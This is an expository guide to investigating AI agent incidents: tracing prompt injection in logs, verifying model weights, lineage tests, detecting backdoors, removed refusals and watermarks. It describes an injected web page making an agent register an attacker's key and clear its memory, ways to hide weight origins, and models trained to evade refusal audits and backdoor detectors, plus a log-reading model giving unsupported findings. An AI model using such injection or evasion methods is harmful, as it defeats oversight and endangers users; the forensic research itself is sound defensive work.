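The harmful instruction may also have come from a third party, through prompt injection. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a program from a website and upload it to GitHub. Text on the web page causes the agent to also register an attacker's access key and then clear its own working memory. In the log, these steps alternate with the ones the user requested.

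The investigator can start by finding where the harmful detail first appeared. Agent transcripts usually separate the user's messages from tool results. If an agent sent money to the wrong account, the investigator searches for the account number in the user's messages and in everything else the agent read before the payment. Finding the number only in an outside document doesn't prove injection, because a user who writes "pay the attached invoice" expects the agent to take the number from the invoice. *AttriGuard* (2026) distinguishes injection from normal work by whether the outside text caused the action or only supplied details for an action that the user's instruction caused.

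AgentTracer is a tool that tries to make this distinction from the log. It works backward from the harmful action:

1. It takes the part of the log between the user's last request and the harmful action.
2. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which earlier result led to each tool call.
3. It checks whether the request allowed each call, looking at the action, its target and any conditions.
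4. It follows the calls that the request did not allow back to their origin. If that is outside content, it reports an injection. Otherwise it does not, because the agent may simply have misunderstood the request or made a mistake.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 600 logs of successful injections, hidden among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, it found the exact line where the planted text had entered. In a smaller comparison it scored 94%, while two general-purpose agents that read the same logs directly scored 70% and 69%. On logs without any injection, it wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.52%) as departures from the request.

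Every incident in the main test was a real injection, so the experiment could not measure how often the tool would attribute a user's own action to an outsider, and that last figure should not be read as that rate. This error matters most in a dispute about alteration. The tool also assumes that the user's request and the log are unchanged. If the user controlled both, the investigator has to check this first. Because the tool compares actions with the request, it is not designed to detect changes to the agent's standing instructions.

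Planted text can also remain in an agent's memory or document store and take effect in a later session. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, built a tool that searches an application's source code for the point where such text entered. It found the entry point in all eight of their test incidents, but it works only for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, not for agents like OpenClaw, where the model decides what to do next. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that when the source can't be traced, investigators may blame the user's instruction even though the decisive input was untrusted data from a tool.

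A language model used to read the logs can also report findings that the logs don't support, even when those findings are correct. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models records from a simulated bank and asked which earlier document an agent had cited for a detail such as an account number. The agent cited documents by labels like "in-3". In one condition the researchers withheld the table linking labels to documents, so in 28 cases the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. One of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet, named a document in 26 of them. It named the correct document 22 times, but nothing in the records it had been given supported those answers. An investigator who uses a model to read logs should ask it for the log entry behind each finding and check that entry by hand.

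## Comparing the model file with the released original

An agent's settings and logs can look normal even when its model is no longer the one the developer released. An investigator who has the model file can start by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the developer published for that version, which takes minutes. If the hashes match, the weights are unchanged.

Large models usually come as several files, and the investigator has to check all of them, including the small ones that hold settings and vocabulary. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, shows a SHA-256 hash for each large file and keeps earlier versions. The version matters because a developer may correct a file after release without renaming it.

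Whoever controls a web page can change a hash published on it, so some developers also sign their models. In the scheme that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released in 2025, the signing software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the results in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest and publishes the signature next to the model. The investigator recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. A developer can sign with its own key or through Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an account, such as a company e-mail address, and records each signing in a public log. Each log entry is dated, which makes it hard to produce a "reference copy" after the incident and pass it off as the original.

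A user who alters a model can sign the altered version, and the signature check will succeed, so the investigator has to look at whose signature it is. A missing signature is weak evidence of alteration, because many developers don't sign their models and people who copy the weights often leave the separate signature file behind.

### When the hashes differ

A mismatch does not prove tampering, because converting a model to another file format changes its bytes, just as quantization does. Developers often release models in the safetensors format, while programs such as Ollama run GGUF files. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices, and the usual converter for Llama-type models reorders the rows of some of them (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Even editing one line of descriptive text in the file's header changes the hash without changing any weights.

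Two more exact checks are worth trying before any statistics. If both files are in safetensors format, their headers list the name and position of each matrix, so the investigator can compare the matrices one at a time. If only a few differ, that is a lead, but finding out what the change did is a separate task. If the user says the file is only a quantized copy, the investigator can quantize the reference copy with the same program and settings and compare the hashes again. A match confirms the user's account, but another mismatch may only mean that the program's version was different.

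### Measuring how close two models are

When the exact checks fail, the investigator needs to know whether the file descends from the developer's model at all. The simplest measure is the cosine between the two sets of weights. Write each model's weights as one long list, a and b, in the same order. Then

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b),

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Identical lists give 1. In unrelated lists, positive and negative products cancel out and the result is close to 0. Ordinary fine-tuning moves each weight so little that the cosine stays near 1.

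Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool, modelDNA, that estimates this cosine from samples of about half a million weights per matrix, taken at the same positions in every model. Before comparing the samples, it converts quantized weights back to ordinary numbers and undoes the reordering of rows. A quantized copy of Mistral-7B, an openly released model, scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Two random lists of half a million numbers typically give a cosine of around 0.001, so a score of 0.003 indicates almost no similarity.

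The measure works less well after heavy retraining. Llemma is a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on hundreds of billions more tokens (word fragments). *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.51 between the two models, while a comparison reprinted in *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) gives 0.01. Because published figures for the same pair differ this much, a low cosine is poor evidence that two models are unrelated.

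### What modelDNA can and cannot distinguish

modelDNA combines the cosine with three other measurements, among them how widely the weights spread in each layer. It compares the result with a database of 37 well-known base models and returns one of eight verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same weights as a known model |
| Quantized copy | Same weights at lower precision |
| Fine-tune | Descendant with modest further training |
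| Same lineage | Descendant with heavier further training |
| Likely merge | Strong matches in two different families |
| Same family, unresolved | Suggestive evidence, or a tie between close relatives |
| No match | No known model fits |
| Insufficient | Too little comparable data |

The tool identifies a parent only if it estimates the probability of descent at 0.90 or more. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it gives no verdict. When it can't compute a measurement, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing data doesn't count as evidence of a match. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

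Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose parentage the publishing organisations had documented. It picked the right parent for all 13 that counted towards the score. None of 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90, and the highest scored 0.66. That score lies inside the abstention band, which they describe as empty in this test. Zero errors in 107 pairs is still compatible with an actual false positive rate of nearly 3%, and the pairs were not independent, because the same models appear in many of them.

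The other two models were cases the tool was not expected to handle. One was SOLAR, built by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool returned "no match" for it, although SOLAR is a true descendant. A "no match" result therefore doesn't rule out that a user started from the developer's model.

The tool is weak at distinguishing a quantized copy from a fine-tune, the distinction that matters most in a dispute over alteration. It labelled one real fine-tune, Nous-Hermes, a quantized copy because training had changed the weights so little that their cosine with Llama 2 was 0.9998. It may also label a heavily quantized model that nobody retrained a fine-tune, because rounding to four bits per weight or fewer changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. It attaches a warning in that case. In both cases, it still identifies the correct parent model.

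### Recovering the recipe of a merged model

A user may also have blended the developer's model with another one, perhaps one that no longer refuses harmful requests. Most merging methods make each new weight an average, or nearly so, of the parents' corresponding weights. Because modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, the merged sample y is roughly the same mixture of the parents' samples x₁, x₂ and so on:

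y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the proportions α add up to 1.

Solving this directly gives unreliable answers, since the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base model and are nearly identical. The remedy is to subtract the base model x₀ from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

This leaves the change that each parent's fine-tuning made. Changes from separate training runs usually have little in common, so an ordinary least-squares fit can separate them.

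Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result "ambiguous" because the mixture removed only 22% of the difference left unexplained by the best single parent, and the threshold for calling a model a merge is 30%. A model that isn't a merge can reach about 25%, so the threshold helps avoid false positives, but it also means the tool can recover the right proportions without confirming the merge.

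The investigator has to supply the list of possible parents, and a wrong list produces wrong proportions. When the list for one model left out its true parent, the fit gave a grandparent a share of 0.44.

### Testing whether two models are independent

Using a similarity score requires choosing a threshold. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* by computing a p-value. Their null hypothesis is that the two models were trained from separately drawn random weights. This is false for a fine-tuned model and its parent, because both trace back to the same random weights.

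The test uses the fact that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, along with their connections, changes nothing in the model's output. If two models are independent, the 5th unit of one has no more reason to resemble the 5th unit of the other than the 900th. The procedure is:

1. Measure the similarity of the two models' weights.
2. Shuffle the units of the first model at random and measure again. Repeat this 99 times.
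3. Count how many shuffled versions are at least as similar as the original, add one, and divide by 100.

If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of a result of 0.01 is exactly 1%. This holds as long as the first model's training treated all units alike, which is normally true. No assumptions about the second model are needed, so a developer can test a user's file without trusting anything the user says about it.

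Ninety-nine shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model, checks whether the pairs are in the original order, and combines the results from all layers. Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values, and those from the faster version were too small for the computer's usual number format. The related pairs included Llemma, the retrained model for which the published cosines disagree. For the unrelated pairs reported alongside them, the faster tests gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

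They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, to see whether similar training alone could cause a false alarm. The lowest of 16 p-values computed at various stages was 0.027, which is about what one should expect from 16 tries. But an investigator using the common 5% cut-off would have called the two models related on that result. An accusation requires a much stricter cut-off, which models that really descend from the original meet easily.

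A small p-value doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. A model trained to imitate another's answers (distillation) counts as independent because the two share no starting weights.

### Disguised weights

Because the order of units is arbitrary, a user can also easily hide a model's origin by shuffling them after altering the model. Shuffling doesn't change the model's answers, but it defeats both the order test and the plain cosine. When Wang and colleagues rearranged the weights of Llama 2 without changing its output, the cosine between the rearranged and original weights fell to 0.39.

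Zhu and colleagues designed another test for this situation. They feed the same text to both models and record each unit's activation, which is how strongly it responds. In most current language models, each unit in certain layers multiplies two such signals together. The test matches the units of the two models by the first signal, then again by the second. Anyone disguising a model has to move both signals of a unit together, or the model stops working. The two matchings therefore agree for related models but not for unrelated ones.

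This test lacks the mathematical guarantee, but in practice its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, and its results for related pairs were almost zero. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also locate shared parts, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

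*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models without running them. It uses the vocabulary tables, in which each row stands for a known word fragment, to work out how someone may have shuffled the weights or flipped their signs. After reversing those changes, it compares the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other, using a similarity measure that rotation doesn't affect. On 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, it separated the two groups perfectly, in under 30 seconds per comparison. The related pairs included pruned models and some with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. Two older methods, HuRef and REEF, made errors on the same pairs. Because the test included only 90 unrelated pairs, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

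### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had trained itself. Within days a group calling itself Honest AGI accused the company of having built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The accusation, made in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), rests on how widely the weights spread in each of four attention matrices at every layer. These measurements give four curves per model. The correlations between the two models' curves ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, with an average of 0.927.

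Unrelated models score near zero with the cosine, but not with this measure. Most of the pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within Alibaba's own Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The score of 0.927 was therefore unusual, but much less so than if unrelated models scored near zero. These comparison scores came from twelve models, or 66 pairs, which is too few to estimate how often unrelated models would score as high.

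Huawei denied plagiarism on 5 July. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Huawei's laboratory said some components drew on open-source code from other models, and that it had followed the licences and marked the copyrights. The accusation was about weights, but the quoted statement is about code, which a company can borrow without copying the weights.

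Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, found the method 99.6% accurate on a public benchmark of related and unrelated models. But Zeng and colleagues warn that summary statistics like those it uses may produce false positives. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that the method's scores for models with independent origins overlapped substantially with those for different-sized models from one series, even near the top of the scale. Developers usually train the sizes in a series separately, so high scores between them suggest that the method partly measures a shared design or training recipe. A model built by closely following Alibaba's recipe might therefore get a high score without using Alibaba's weights.

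Wang and colleagues tested the same two models with their own method, which is harder to fool by rearranging weights, and got a similarity of 0.93. A coding model from the Qwen2.5 series scored 0.87 against Qwen2.5-14B. But Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies, scored 0.78 against each other. Wang and colleagues concluded that there was a potential connection and that "further evidence is needed". Their method uses the same attention matrices as the original one, so the two results are not fully independent. Together the results justify suspicion of Pangu, but neither gives the probability of a false match.

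### False matches

Some fingerprints depend on text that the investigator feeds into the models, and the choice of text can make unrelated models appear to match. Zhang and colleagues showed this by testing HuRef on two such models, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5-7B. They repeatedly swapped word fragments in the input and kept the swaps that raised the similarity score. After 100 rounds, the score had risen from 28% to 95% without any change to either model.

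REEF, which compares activations, gave misleading results without any such search. When Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with seven unrelated models, the scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 on one standard set of questions and from 0.59 to 0.68 on a set of film reviews. Someone who wanted a match could report only the film-review scores.

A user who replaced the developer's model with another would benefit from a false match, because it would make the harmful model look like the developer's. The parties to a dispute should therefore agree on the test inputs before anyone sees a score, or use a method that reads only the weights. Faking a match in the weights appears harder. Zhang and colleagues tried to retrain Llama 2 so that their own fingerprinting method, SELF, would match it to a Qwen model. The retraining ruined the model's ability to predict text, and SELF still matched it to Llama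 2.

### Ancestry does not identify who made the change

SELF also shows that a model's ancestry reveals little about whether it was altered. Zhang and colleagues found that Alibaba's official Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B and a version with its refusals removed were both at a distance of 0.6330 from the base model. SELF uses only two of the attention matrices in each layer, and the edit probably didn't change those. A court that heard only the ancestry result would learn that the user's model came from Alibaba's, but not that its refusals had been removed.

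Even when a comparison shows an edit, the weights don't record who made it. Other people may have changed the developer's model before it reached the user, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. The investigator should therefore compare the user's file with published variants as well as with the developer's release. If its hash matches a variant that a stranger posted months earlier, the user probably downloaded the change rather than making it, but still chose to run it. If it matches none, the user may have made the edit or received it privately, and the file would be the same in either case.

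## Working out what a change to the weights did

Once an investigator knows which released model a file descends from, subtracting the released weights from the examined ones leaves only the change. For each matrix W in the model,

ΔW = W (examined) − W (reference).

The reference has to be the exact version the user started from, because otherwise ΔW also contains the developer's own changes. This mistake is hard to notice from ΔW alone. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) compared an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the main published version of its base model and got a cosine of 0.00. An intermediate checkpoint that the developer had published separately scored 0.995 and was probably the real parent. Yet ΔW was about as concentrated when measured from the wrong version as from the likely parent.

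### Rank and singular vectors

Each matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Suppose the weights of a very small one changed by these amounts, in thousandths:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Output 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Output 3 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Every row is a multiple of (3, 0, 4), so the change has rank one, meaning it responds to only one direction of input. An input of length 1 in that direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), shifts the output by (10, 5, 10), which has length 15. An input at right angles to it, such as (0.8, 0, −0.6), doesn't shift the output. The input direction and the output direction are the matrix's leading singular vectors, and 15 is its leading singular value. Larger matrices have many such pairs, ranked by singular value.

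If tiny rounding errors add two more singular values of 1 each, the rank rises to three, but the change is still almost entirely in one direction. The leading direction accounts for 225/227, or 99%, of the sum of the squared singular values.

A narrow edit changes the weights in few directions because it affects the response to few kinds of input. *Behemoth* (2026) reports that when full fine-tuning taught a small test model a single new fact, fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the change in the weights. Broad training adjusts the response to many kinds of input at once, so it needs more directions. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) found that in two released chat models, gemma-2b-it and mistral-7b-it, nearly all the weight differences from the base models were full rank or close to it.

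Low rank is still weak evidence of a targeted edit. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, restricts every change to a few directions, often about 16, whatever the training data. Different measures of rank can also give different results for the same change. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on ordinary instructions and counted the directions whose singular values were at least 1% of the largest. The count was 97% of the maximum, against 99.6% for random noise, so the change looked almost completely diffuse. By a measure that gives more weight to the leading directions, the same change had a rank 4.5 times lower than noise. The most concentrated change came from training on Wikipedia text with the words in scrambled order, which is not a targeted edit. An investigator who reports a rank should therefore report the same measure for random noise and for a harmless fine-tune of the same model.

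### Monitoring the leading directions

The singular vectors are more informative than the rank. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the leading ones often correspond to behavior the model acquired in fine-tuning. Their tool, WeightWatch, works as follows:

1. It computes ΔW for two matrices in each layer, chosen because their output goes straight into the model's running state.
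2. It takes the 20 leading output directions of each.
3. It runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records the range of cosines between the model's activations and each direction.
4. It flags any later conversation that falls outside one of these ranges.

The main test used models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In these models, the hidden behavior was answering harmful requests. The other test used models after "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget a subject. The tool had to flag questions about that subject.

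| Change to the model | Relevant conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, multiple triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three types | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor by corrupted human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
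| Unlearning of harmful content | 95% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% result to the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". These words also occur in ordinary conversations, so the tool had learned to treat them as normal. The result was much better with other trigger words.

After an incident, an investigator could run the logged conversation through the user's model in the same way. A flag would suggest that the fine-tuning influenced the answer, which neither a hash nor an ancestry test can show. The ordinary conversations have to come from another source, since the user's logs may contain many examples of the behavior in question.

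WeightWatch can also help when nobody knows what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three released chat models and had a language model summarise what the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations on each direction had in common. Some directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney. One of the three models, OLMo, has public training data, and about 0.1% of a sample of that data was Midjourney prompts. But the method missed larger subjects. Between 2% and 4% of the sample was political, and no direction was labelled that way. A subject's absence from the labels is therefore poor evidence that the user didn't train on it.

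### Activation differences

Another approach is to compare the two models' internal activations on the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 passages through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at the first five word fragments of each passage, then averaged the results. The average difference contained information about the subject of the training, even though the passages were unrelated to it.

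The difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models can be read in two ways. One is to find the words it most resembles. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "art". The other is to amplify the difference and add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the baking model then produced something like a cake recipe.

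To measure how much these traces reveal, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also query both models five times. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent with 50 queries but no traces did so for 39%. Both agents were less successful at identifying details. The first agent earned at least four of five points for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. Another language model graded the answers.

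The traces remained readable when the comparison used an earlier version of the model, from before its chat training, so an investigator without the exact reference copy may still learn something. But all 33 models had narrow training, and the traces fade when the data is more varied. Adding one part of unrelated text to ten parts of training data weakened them considerably, and with equal parts the agent could no longer reliably name the subject of the training. Broad chat training left almost no readable traces. A user who fine-tuned a model on a mixed set of company documents might leave no usable trace, even without trying to hide anything.

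Comparing outputs works better than comparing activations when the training data is mixed with unrelated text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next word fragment, and listed the fragments whose scores fine-tuning had raised most often. The list identified the training subject better than activation differences did at every mixture they tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data.

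A model can be trained to describe its own changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of small fine-tunes with known hidden topics and used them to train an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model name its topic. On 100 new fine-tunes, the add-on scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for asking the models without it. An add-on trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, so the method is not ready for cases where the kind of change is unknown.

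All these methods can detect that a model was trained without detecting whether the training made it harmful. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained backdoored models and, for each, a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger near the top for several backdoored models, but ranked it just as high for the controls. They also found that someone who knows which method an investigator will use can train a model to evade it. Measures that hid a backdoor from the weight-based methods left it visible to the activation and output methods, and vice versa, so an investigator should use at least one of each kind.

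### Detecting refusal removal

When a model has given harmful help, the developer is likely to allege that someone removed its refusals. In a model that refuses harmful requests, harmful and harmless requests produce different activations, and removing refusals usually disturbs this separation. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested whether measuring the separation is enough to detect the change. The check classified 10 of 14 models correctly (71%). One uncensored model, DarkIdol, complied with nearly every harmful test request, yet its separation was intact.

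In Messenger's results, quantizing a Llama model to four bits changed the separation by at most 4.4%, so a user who blames quantization for a large drop has a weak defence. But the unaltered official release of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 showed little separation and complied with 95% of the harmful requests. A harmful answer from a user's copy of that model would therefore be almost no evidence that the user had altered it.

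Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combined activations with weights. The audit uses two signals, both measured against a trusted reference:

- **The activation gap.** Using 500 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the audit measures how far apart the activations are in the examined model, along the direction that separates them in the reference. It divides this by the same distance in the reference. A result near 1 means that the refusal mechanism is intact, and a result near 0 that it is gone.
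- **The weight energy.** This is the leading direction's share of ΔW, the quantity that was 99% in the small example above, averaged over matrices in the middle layers. It is high when the edit is concentrated.

The audit measures two signals, the activation gap and the weight energy, in standard deviations from the average of a comparison group. It then reverses the sign of the activation gap and adds the two. A high total suggests that the model's refusals were removed. The activation gap is specific to refusals but misses some ways of removing them, such as edits that spread the removal over several directions. It also misses removal in some reasoning models, where the decision to refuse forms in the written reasoning, after the gap is measured. The weight energy catches most of these cases but also reacts to harmless edits.

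Hurtado assembled a registry of 273 models, but the results are based on only 94 because everything had to run on one workstation. Of these, 57 were uncensored and 37 were harmless fine-tunes, merges and instruction-tuned versions. Hurtado used a safety classifier to determine which models counted as uncensored. Another 14 models were labeled uncensored but still refused harmful requests, so Hurtado left them out.

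The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the activation gap alone and 0.90 for the weight energy alone. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

An investigator needs a threshold for flagging a model, which AUROC doesn't supply. With the threshold that best fitted these 94 models, the audit caught 53 of the 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones. A fairer test sets the threshold on some model families and applies it to a family left out of that step. In that test, the audit caught 90% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of uncensored models caught and the share of harmless ones cleared,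 was 0.89.

These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 8 (0.90 divided by 0.11), which is useful but far from conclusive. If 100 of 1,000 fine-tuned models had lost their refusals, the audit would flag about 90 of those and 99 of the other 900, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. The test included only 37 harmless models, so the real false positive rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Hurtado recommends using the audit to decide which models deserve a closer look.

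Hurtado also mapped the conditions under which the audit fails:

- **A false reference.** If the "original" is itself an altered copy, the two models look alike and both signals come out normal. This worked in both cases Hurtado tried, and it takes no technical skill. An honest mix-up does less damage: comparing an altered chat model with its earlier base version lowered the weight energy from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect.
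- **Deliberate evasion.** Someone who holds the weights and knows the audit can train a model to pass it. Hurtado did this with one small model, which then gave unsafe answers to all 20 test requests and lost some of its ability in mathematics.
- **Strengthened refusals.** An edit that makes a model refuse more can have a weight energy of 1.0 as well. The harmless group contained no such models, so the false positive rate may be too low for users who tightened the safeguards.

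The false reference matters most in a dispute, so the hash or signature check on the reference copy has to come before the audit.

### Why lost refusals do not show intent

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so their loss doesn't show that anyone meant to remove them. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five ordinary datasets. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after a short training run on 1,600 general instructions, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

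How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the data. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened them in all 21 LoRA fine-tunes of the seven main models, while training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. Training settings seem to matter too, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same Llama model after training on the same mathematics problems. So a user who says "I only trained it on our help-desk answers" may be giving a true and sufficient explanation for weakened refusals.

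The model's activations also don't establish whether a user weakened its refusals on purpose. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated the two in all 138 models, including those that had become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in those models, against 87% in the rest. Earlier work they cite found that deliberate training on harmful requests also leaves the separation at the end of the request nearly unchanged, so finding it intact isn't evidence of an accident. Hurtado's activation gap is measured at the last token of the prompt, and harmless fine-tuning can probably lower it too.

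The best sign that someone deliberately edited the weights is probably a difference of almost exactly rank one across many matrices, together with an activation gap near zero. Hurtado found this combination after a standard refusal removal, whereas in Altaf's fine-tunes on instructions, Wikipedia and code, the leading direction accounted for less than 10% of the total. But a LoRA fine-tune can also produce a rank-one difference, and nobody has measured how often harmless training produces the combination.

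The user's training files are therefore important evidence. Harmful requests paired with compliant answers would contradict a claim that the user weakened the refusals by accident. Ordinary files are weaker evidence of an accident, because *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can prepare harmless-looking data that weakens refusals.

An investigator who has the files can also repeat the training and see whether the refusals weaken again. One repetition isn't enough, because results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the seed. The share of harmful requests answered typically differed by 5 percentage points between runs, and once by 26. If the user's software recorded the seed, the investigator should use it. Otherwise,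 several runs will show whether the deployed model falls within the range that training on the files produces.

Checkpoints show when the refusals weakened. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed, harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 percentage points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. A user who saved only the later checkpoints may have missed the start of the decline. If every checkpoint still refuses but the deployed file, supposedly a copy of the last checkpoint, does not, the change is harder to explain as a side effect of training, because someone would have had to change or replace the file after the recorded training ended.

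## Marks placed in the weights before release

A developer can prepare for a dispute by placing a mark in a model's weights before releasing it. A robust mark should survive later changes, so finding it in a user's model helps show that the model descends from the marked release. A fragile mark should break when anyone changes the weights, so a broken one helps show that a change took place. Finding a robust mark in a harmful model helps show where the model came from, but not whether the user altered it, because the mark would also be there if the weights were unchanged.

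Many papers call deliberate marks "fingerprints", but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, use that word only for properties a model has without anyone adding them, and call a deliberately added signal a "watermark".

### A bit string hidden in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first watermark for a deep network. The developer keeps a secret table of random numbers X, in which each row has one number for every weight w in a chosen layer. Each row yields one bit:

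bit j = 1 if Xⱼ₁w₁ + Xⱼ₂w₂ + … ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

With weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5 and a secret row of 1, 2 and −1, the sum is 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.6, so the bit is 0. If the developer wants a 1 there, the weights have to shift until the sum is no longer negative. Training can do this while the model learns its ordinary task:

total loss = task loss + λ × mark loss.

The mark loss is high when sums have the wrong sign, and λ (0.01 in the experiments) sets how much it counts. A large network can do its task about equally well with many different sets of weights, so training can usually find a set that also carries the mark. Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into one layer of a small image classifier. The classifier's error rate was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it. They reported that the mark survived fine-tuning and removing 65% of the weights.

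Each bit read from an unrelated model has an independent one-in-two chance of matching, so all 256 would match with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, provided the developer fixed the key before seeing that model. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the scheme as vulnerable to rewriting.

Merging a marked model with another by averaging their weights also averages the sums that encode the mark's bits. Suppose a sum is 0.6 in the marked model and −0.2 in the other. An equal merge gives 0.2, which is still positive, so the bit survives. If the marked model contributes only a fifth, the sum is 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04, and the bit flips.

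Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, built a related mark for language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It uses the model's activations on a secret set of texts, along directions that matter to its predictions but change little under compression. Reading the mark requires the weights. After LoRA fine-tuning, they recovered 87.5% of the mark's bits from three of five models and all the bits from the other two. After quantization, they recovered all the bits from four models and 87.5% from the fifth.

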